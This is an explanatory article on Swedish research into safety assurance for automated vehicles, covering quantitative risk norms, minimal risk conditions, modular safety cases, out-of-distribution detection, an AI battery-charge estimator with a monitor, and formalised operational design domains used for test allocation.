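Other work has not settled the question either. According to Gyllenhammar and colleagues, the ISO/TS 5083 guidance suggests numerical criteria for acceptable risk but remains at a high level. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, by Favaro, Schnelle and colleagues at Waymo, proposes 12 criteria, including system safety, for deciding whether a system is ready for release. Using several criteria makes it harder to approve a release on the basis of one good number, but it also leaves more to the reviewers' judgement.

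### What the project left undone

The partners spent less effort than planned on evaluating their methods with prototype tools because, Warg explains, the main advances came late in the project. One of these was the QRN, which the paper illustrates only with made-up figures. Warg and colleagues warn readers not to use these figures in a real safety case. ESPLANADE therefore showed how a developer could organise the argument, but not that anyone could complete it for a real vehicle.

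Warg's list of remaining work includes designing a system to meet QRN goals, verifying that it does, managing risk during driving, and defining the minimal risk condition, the state a vehicle should reach when it cannot safely continue. Stopping in the lane, as in the truck example, is one option, but it may be dangerous. Warg worked on this again with Magnus Gyllenhammar, Mattias Brännström and others in *Minimal risk condition for safety assurance of automated driving systems* (2021), which argues for a hierarchy of such conditions to suit different faults. For instance, a vehicle that has lost one camera might be able to reach the next exit, while one with failing brakes might have to stop sooner.

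### Precautionary safety

Gyllenhammar and Brännström were at Zenuity when they wrote the QRN paper with Warg. Gyllenhammar had begun an industrial doctorate at KTH in 2019 while employed by Zenuity, which later became Zenseact, according to KTH's *Magnus Gyllenhammar*. In his thesis, *Efficient Strategies for Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems* (2025), he connected the norm to the decisions an ADS makes on the road. Philip Koopman, the critic of net risk metrics, was his opponent at the defence.

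*A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases* (2022) links the QRN's limits to driving decisions, using collisions with pedestrians as an example. The permitted chance of a collision per encounter is the average time between encounters with pedestrians, divided by the minimum average time between accidents. If a pedestrian steps in front of the vehicle once every 1,000 hours, and the norm permits one fatal collision every 100 million hours, the vehicle may fatally hit no more than one such pedestrian in 100,000. On a road where pedestrians step out ten times as often, the limit is one in a million, so the vehicle may have to slow down.

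Precautionary safety extends this reasoning to many kinds of accident and applies it while the vehicle drives. The ADS accounts for events that it cannot yet detect but that statistics show are possible, such as an animal running into the road. For each type of accident, it combines three probabilities: that the vehicle is in a given scene, that something dangerous happens there, and that an accident follows despite the vehicle's response. It compares the result with the norm and adjusts its speed and planned braking until the risk is within the limits.

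*A Framework for Precautionary Safety for Automated Driving Systems* (Gyllenhammar, Rodrigues de Campos and colleagues, 2026) tests this in a simulated case study where a pedestrian may walk into the road ahead while another car follows. Hard braking helps the pedestrian but makes a rear-end collision more likely. An earlier poster on the same method, *A Methodology for Runtime Assessment of the Quantitative Risk Norm for ADSs*, explains how the two risks together determine the highest permitted speed. When no car is following, the automated driving system may brake harder, which makes it better at avoiding pedestrians.

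A simple calculation illustrates the trade-off. If a pedestrian appears 15 metres ahead and the vehicle brakes at once at 8 m/s², it can stop in time from about 56 km/h. If it should brake at only 4 m/s² because of the car behind, that speed falls to about 39 km/h. The real method uses probabilities for many distances and outcomes, so it would not produce exactly these speeds.

In the simulations, setting limits at several levels of injury also improved safety, which supports the QRN's use of separate consequence classes. This evidence is modest, because the simulations cover only two kinds of collision and come from a group that includes one of the norm's original authors. In their 2025 safety argument, Gyllenhammar and colleagues had written that a working system would still need reliable estimates of what its sensors can and cannot detect, a method that covers every relevant type of accident,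 and a simplified model that the vehicle can run quickly enough on the road.

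## How can a vehicle be shown to stay safe when its software is updated or machine-learned?

A developer needs a complete safety case for every version of a vehicle's software, because a change to one part can undermine the argument for another. Frequent updates make this hard, but RISE says automated vehicles will need them because traffic rules change and because a developer can launch a vehicle for a limited use, then extend that use as engineers learn more. Erdogan, Strandberg and colleagues (2024), including Warg's long-time co-author Rolf Johansson, also consider frequent new versions essential for automated driving.

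### Building the safety case in pieces

During ESPLANADE, Warg worked on this problem with Johansson, Hans Blom and Jonas Borg. In *Continuous Deployment for Dependable Systems with Continuous Assurance Cases* (2019), Warg, Blom and colleagues proposed that engineers update the safety case along with the product instead of writing it at the end.

They build the vehicle from replaceable components, each with a safety contract of the kind Warg had worked with since 2014. Each component also has its own part of the safety case, with evidence that it meets its contract. The top-level argument has to show that the contracts fit together and that the vehicle is safe if every component meets its own. Assessors review the parts during development, so they do not have to start from scratch before each release.

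In an invented example, three components have to stop a car for a pedestrian:

- The camera reports a pedestrian 60 metres ahead within 0.1 seconds, assuming daylight and a clean lens.
- The driving software requests full braking within 0.2 seconds of the report, assuming that the report is at most 0.1 seconds old.
- The brakes reach 8 m/s² within 0.3 seconds of the request, assuming dry asphalt.

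At 90 km/h, the car travels 15 metres during those 0.6 seconds and another 39 while braking. It needs 54 metres and has 60.

Now the manufacturer replaces the camera with one that recognises pedestrians at 80 metres but takes 0.15 seconds to report them. Engineers have to recheck three parts of the argument:

1. The camera's piece needs new evidence, since the old test results are for a different camera.
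2. The driving software's assumption no longer holds. Its engineers must show that it still works with reports 0.15 seconds old, and then change its contract.
3. The stopping distance in the top-level argument rises to about 55 metres, which is still short enough.

The brakes' piece can stay as it is, because nothing in their contract depends on the camera.

The method also helps with product variants. A manufacturer with three cameras, four versions of the driving software and five brake systems can build 60 different vehicles. It would need 12 pieces, one for each component, instead of 60 safety cases, although it would still have to check that each combination fits together.

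Contracts cover only the dependencies somebody thought to write down. If the new camera draws more current and disturbs the brake controller, but no contract mentions the power supply, the check will pass even though the car may be unsafe.

### SALIENCE4CAV

Warg continued this work as manager of SALIENCE4CAV, which ran from January 2021 to December 2023, half a year longer than SAFER had announced. Vinnova contributed SEK 8,689,939, about 48 percent of the SEK 18 million budget. RISE's partners were KTH, Zenseact, Veoneer, Agreat, Comentor, Qamcom, Semcon and the mining equipment maker Epiroc.

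The project had four themes. Safety assurance covered continuous safety cases and the QRN. Safety design included the ODD and what a vehicle should do when it cannot continue. The third theme was machine learning. The fourth, variational safety, was about keeping the safety argument valid across product variants and over a product's lifetime. KTH contributed formal, mathematical reasoning about these variants.

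The partners described their results in 15 publications, on subjects ranging from precautionary driving to safety contracts for agile development. According to RISE, they developed the methods mainly in theory, in some cases supported by simulations. They validated the results through peer review, presentations and comments from the industrial partners. Reviewers can find faults in a method's reasoning, but they cannot tell from such a review whether a development team could follow the method for every release of a real vehicle.

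### Recognising unfamiliar input

Some updates replace a neural network with a newly trained one. Engineers cannot tell what has changed in such a network just by reading it, and its output becomes less reliable when the input differs from the examples it was trained on. A network trained on summer roads may misjudge a road covered in snow. Out-of-distribution detection flags inputs unlike the training data.

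Henriksson, Ursing and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection as Support for Autonomous Driving Safety Lifecycle*, with Warg and his RISE colleague Anders Thorsén among the eight authors, propose three uses for it:

- Before release, the developer can measure how often unfamiliar inputs occur and use the result as one criterion for deciding whether the software is ready.
- When choosing or extending the ODD, engineers can add the unfamiliar inputs to the training data.
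- On the road, a series of unfamiliar inputs can be a reason for the vehicle to consider stopping.

It makes sense for a vehicle to wait for several flagged images in a row before reacting, because this reduces false alarms. Suppose a detector wrongly flags one ordinary image in 100 and the camera takes 30 images a second. A vehicle that reacted to every flag would have a false alarm about every three seconds. If it waited for five flags in a row, and the errors were independent, it would have one about every ten years of continuous driving. But consecutive images look almost the same, so errors would often occur together and false alarms would be much more common.

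Henriksson and Ursing later worked on an experiment with such a detector, without Warg. In *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets* (2024), Henriksson, Berger and colleagues tested three networks that assign each pixel of a street image to one of 19 classes, such as road or pedestrian. All three had been trained on Cityscapes, a collection of images mainly from German cities. The tests used about 107,000 images from Cityscapes and three other collections, recorded in Germany, the United States and Israel.

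For each pixel, a network produces 19 scores, one per class. The researchers calculated the usual pattern of scores for each class from up to a million correctly classified pixels. They then measured how far each new pixel's scores were from the pattern for its predicted class, using the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for normal variation. With only one score, this distance is the number of standard deviations from the average. If road pixels score 0.95 on average with a standard deviation of 0.02, a score of 0.85 is five standard deviations away and looks suspicious. In a class with a standard deviation of 0.1, the same gap would be only one standard deviation, which is unremarkable.

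The system gives no answer for pixels that are too far from the pattern. A stricter limit reduces risk, which the researchers define as one minus the overlap between the predicted and true areas, but it also reduces coverage, the share of pixels that get an answer. Their example safety requirement was at most 15 percent risk and at least 50 percent coverage. On Cityscapes' own validation images, the networks had average overlaps of 0.801 to 0.825, which implies a risk of roughly 17 to 20 percent. The networks would need to reject some pixels to meet the 15 percent limit, even in familiar surroundings.

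Henriksson and colleagues found that rejecting pixels could greatly reduce the risk, even on datasets the networks had not been trained on. But it also reduced coverage, and the rejected pixels may be the ones that show a pedestrian. The researchers stress that a complete perception system would need stricter limits. Their detector also uses the network's scores rather than the image itself, so it can miss a strange object that the network classifies as something ordinary with high confidence.

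### Stopping when the trip cannot continue

A vehicle that cannot safely continue should reach a minimal risk condition, which FAME's European glossary entry *Minimal risk condition (MRC)* (2023) describes as a stable, stopped state. A vehicle may need to do this after a mechanical breakdown or a failure of its automated driving system, when it leaves its operational design domain, or when a human driver does not respond to a request.

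In a 2021 paper, Gyllenhammar, Warg and colleagues explain that a safety case is valid only if the vehicle stays within its operational design domain (ODD). If the ODD excludes snow and it starts snowing halfway through a trip, the vehicle needs a plan for stopping, and the developer has to include that stop in the safety case.

A rough calculation shows why the paper calls for a hierarchy of such conditions rather than just one. Suppose a vehicle standing in its lane has a one in 100,000 chance per minute of being hit, and help takes 30 minutes to arrive. The total risk is about 3 in 10,000. If the vehicle could instead reach a safe lay-by in two minutes, driving on would be safer as long as each minute of driving was less than 15 times as risky as a minute of standing still.

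According to *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026), stopping does not necessarily reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and a vehicle has to take its surroundings into account. In *Automated vehicles*, Kröger and Brettin (2026) point out that regulations require a vehicle to reach a minimal risk condition but give no details on how it should leave that condition. They consider returning the vehicle to traffic or letting it limp to another position, depending on a health check. They think the ADS could do more of this itself, but that outside help appears indispensable at least while such vehicles are being introduced.

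SALIENCE4CAV also covered cooperating vehicles, where one vehicle stopping affects the others. In a mine, for example, a truck that stops on the only ramp could block every truck behind it.

### The 2025 papers and their authors

Four papers from 2025 deal with the more practical questions of how to assess an AI component, describe an ODD, choose a test environment and run the tests. Martin Skoglund, who works in the same RISE unit as Warg, is first author on all four. The two had been writing together since at least 2019, according to Mälardalen University's *Martin Skoglund*.

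Thorsén also co-wrote all four papers. He has a doctorate in microelectromechanical systems and measurement technology, and RISE says he spent about ten years at Ericsson, mainly on radio systems. Hans Hansson and Sasikumar Punnekkat of Mälardalen University in Västerås co-wrote the papers on describing ODDs and choosing test environments. Both had written two papers with Skoglund and Warg in 2021. The European project SUNRISE and a Swedish industrial doctoral school, RELIANT, supported the work.

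### An AI that estimates battery charge

An electric car must estimate how full its battery is, both to predict its range and to avoid overcharging. If the estimate is too low, the car may keep charging a full battery, which can overheat and, in extreme cases, catch fire. Conventional software calculates the charge from measurements such as the current flowing in and out. A neural network may better capture how a battery behaves as it ages and the temperature changes, but it is much harder to check how the network arrives at its estimate.

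Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025), in *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles*, examined how an independent assessor could judge such a network. In their approach, the assessor applies ISO 26262 to the conventional parts around the AI model and ISO/PAS 8800, a newer document on AI safety in road vehicles, to the model itself.

A "safety cage" is a simple monitor without AI that checks the battery's voltage and temperature and can block the network's estimate if it falls outside a safe range. Engineers can then place the strictest requirements on the monitor, which is easier to analyse than the network. If the monitor can't catch every dangerous failure, some of the safety requirements still fall on the network.

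The team tested how faulty input affects a network that other researchers had trained on six discharge cycles of a lithium-ion cell. The network estimates the charge from 300 consecutive readings of voltage, current and temperature, all rescaled to between 0 and 1. The computer stores each reading as 64 bits, and the team forced one bit at a time to stay at 0 or 1 for a whole discharge cycle. They did this for 62 bits in each of the three inputs, which gives 372 combinations, and compared the estimates with those from correct data.

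The effect of a fault depended heavily on which bit it hit. Some bits set the overall size of a number, while others only add fine detail. One stuck bit can turn a reading of 0.4 into 1.6, but another would change it by far less than a millionth. Faults in the size bits caused large errors, while the effect of faults in the detail bits quickly faded. Min (2025), in *Your electric car doesn’t use AI for battery charging yet*, reported that even minor corruptions made the estimate deviate significantly. The paper supports a narrower conclusion, since large errors in the estimate went with large changes in the data.

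Voltage faults caused the largest errors, followed by current and then temperature. Bits stuck at 0 distorted the temperature data most, even though temperature faults affected the estimate least. Some faults also stayed hidden for a long time. One voltage bit stuck at 1 had a significant effect only once the charge fell below about 44 percent, because its correct value was already 1 until then, so a test that stopped at half charge would have missed the fault.

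These results are good evidence that this network needs protection, but Skoglund and colleagues left the evaluation of the monitor for later. That evaluation will need to cover shared sensors, because the monitor also relies on voltage. If it and the network read the same faulty sensor, both may go wrong.

### Writing the ODD as code

Engineers usually describe an ODD in ordinary language, which people can interpret differently and test software cannot easily use. *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) instead describes ODDs in Pkl, a language Apple developed for configuring software. Its template is based on the ISO 34503 standard's list of driving conditions, such as road types, weather and traffic.

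An engineer fills in the template to describe a particular ODD. Some entries have default values, but for others the engineer must choose, such as whether traffic drives on the left or the right. The software checks that values are within their permitted ranges. In one example, it rejects an ODD with a speed limit of 31 because the template allows at most 30. The software can convert an accepted ODD into standard data formats or a diagram for human reviewers.

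The team judged the result against eight criteria of their own and found that it met five fully. It met the other three only in part:

- People can read the ODD, but someone has to translate carefully between the standard's terms and the code.
- Pkl has no built-in way to track versions and trace requirements, so developers need other tools for that.
- The link to running tests still needs work.

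They call the template an initial proof of concept and warn that it may contain errors or lack elements. The automatic check is useful for catching slips, but it cannot establish whether 30 was a safe limit. In April 2025, ASAM released version 1.0.0 of OpenODD, a competing industry standard that Warg has worked on (ASAM, 2025). The team planned to check whether their approach is compatible with it.

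### Choosing where to run a test

Developers can test an ADS in simulation, on real hardware in a laboratory, on a test track or on the road. Simulation is cheap and safe, but it may leave out the effect being tested. Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025), in *Methodology for Test Case Allocation based on a Formalized ODD*, extended the Pkl template so that software can check whether a test environment is good enough for a given test.

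They added four properties, each with a level from 1 to 3: how well the environment protects people from danger, how complex a test it can handle, how realistic the surroundings are, and how closely the system under test resembles the real product. Engineers use the same template to describe the test's requirements and the environment's capabilities, and the software compares the two entry by entry.

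Their example is a truck reversing towards a loading dock, where a camera on the building is used to detect people behind the truck. Low sun can blind the camera. The team compared CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, with a setup with a scale-model truck and real hardware. CARLA lets users set the sun's position, but the team did not trust it to reproduce glare, so they gave it the lowest level for realism of the tested system when the sun was at most 10 degrees above the horizon and within 10 degrees of a particular direction. The software rejected CARLA for the test and accepted the scale truck.

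The comparison worked as intended, but it relied on the engineers already knowing that CARLA simulates glare poorly. The software mainly helps them apply such knowledge consistently across an ODD with about 300 adjustable elements.

The software can also make mistakes with ranges, because it only checks that a required number is no higher than the environment's maximum. If a test needs −20 °C and a laboratory can provide −10 to 40 °C, the software would accept the laboratory because −20 is below 40. Skoglund and colleagues acknowledge that they still have to solve this problem.

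### Trying the whole process on a truck

In *Demonstrating a Scenario-Based Safety Assurance Framework in Practice* (2025), Skoglund, Thorsén and colleagues combined these steps for the same kind of reversing truck. They followed a simplified version of SUNRISE's safety assurance framework, which leads from requirements and an ODD through test scenarios to a judgement about safety. The paper credits Warg only with reviewing and editing. Skoglund devised the concept and method, and he, Thorsén and Ramana Reddy Avula did the investigation and wrote the draft.

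The team built a basic automatic reversing function and ran it in the CARLA simulator and on a 1:14-scale model truck. They defined the scenarios using recordings of real parking manoeuvres with a full-size Volvo truck at Chalmers. They chose three measures: how precisely the truck docks, whether it stays inside a safety zone, and whether the camera can detect objects under different conditions.

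For docking, they made 50 simulated runs and 10 with the model truck, all from the same intended starting position. The last column gives the model truck's figures multiplied by 14, for comparison with a full-size truck.

| Docking error, in metres | Simulation | Model truck | Model truck × 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, sideways | −0.199 | −0.018 | −0.25 |
| Range, sideways | 0.03 | 0.043 | 0.60 |
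| Average, lengthwise | 0.268 | −0.003 | −0.04 |
| Range, lengthwise | 0.40 | 0.074 | 1.04 |

Skoglund and colleagues conclude that the truck docked with high precision and consistency. That is true of the simulated truck's sideways position, but a truck can be consistent and still miss its target. Their sketch of users' needs, based on talks with truck drivers, appears to allow errors of at most 0.2 metres, and the simulated truck's average lengthwise error was larger. Scaled up to full size, the model truck's results would also vary much more than the simulated ones. Part of that variation probably comes from satellite positioning, since a one-centimetre error on the model corresponds to 14 centimetres on a real truck.

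For the safety zone, the team varied the starting position in 200 simulations and 17 runs with the model truck. Most runs stayed close to the planned path, but some that started near the edges of the staging area strayed further, and the truck occasionally left the zone. The team blamed inaccurate positioning. They did not set a firm pass mark because they were mainly testing the method.

They examined only whether the framework could identify suitable environments for testing object detection. They did not test the detection itself, which the system needs to notice a person behind the truck. They also had no scenario database, and a fenced logistics yard is much simpler than a public road.

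Even so, measures like these could be useful after an update, since rerunning 200 simulations is far easier than repeating a road trial. Skoglund and colleagues also want developers to keep measuring after the vehicle enters service. Ageing components and changing surroundings can make a machine-learned function less reliable even when its software hasn't changed.
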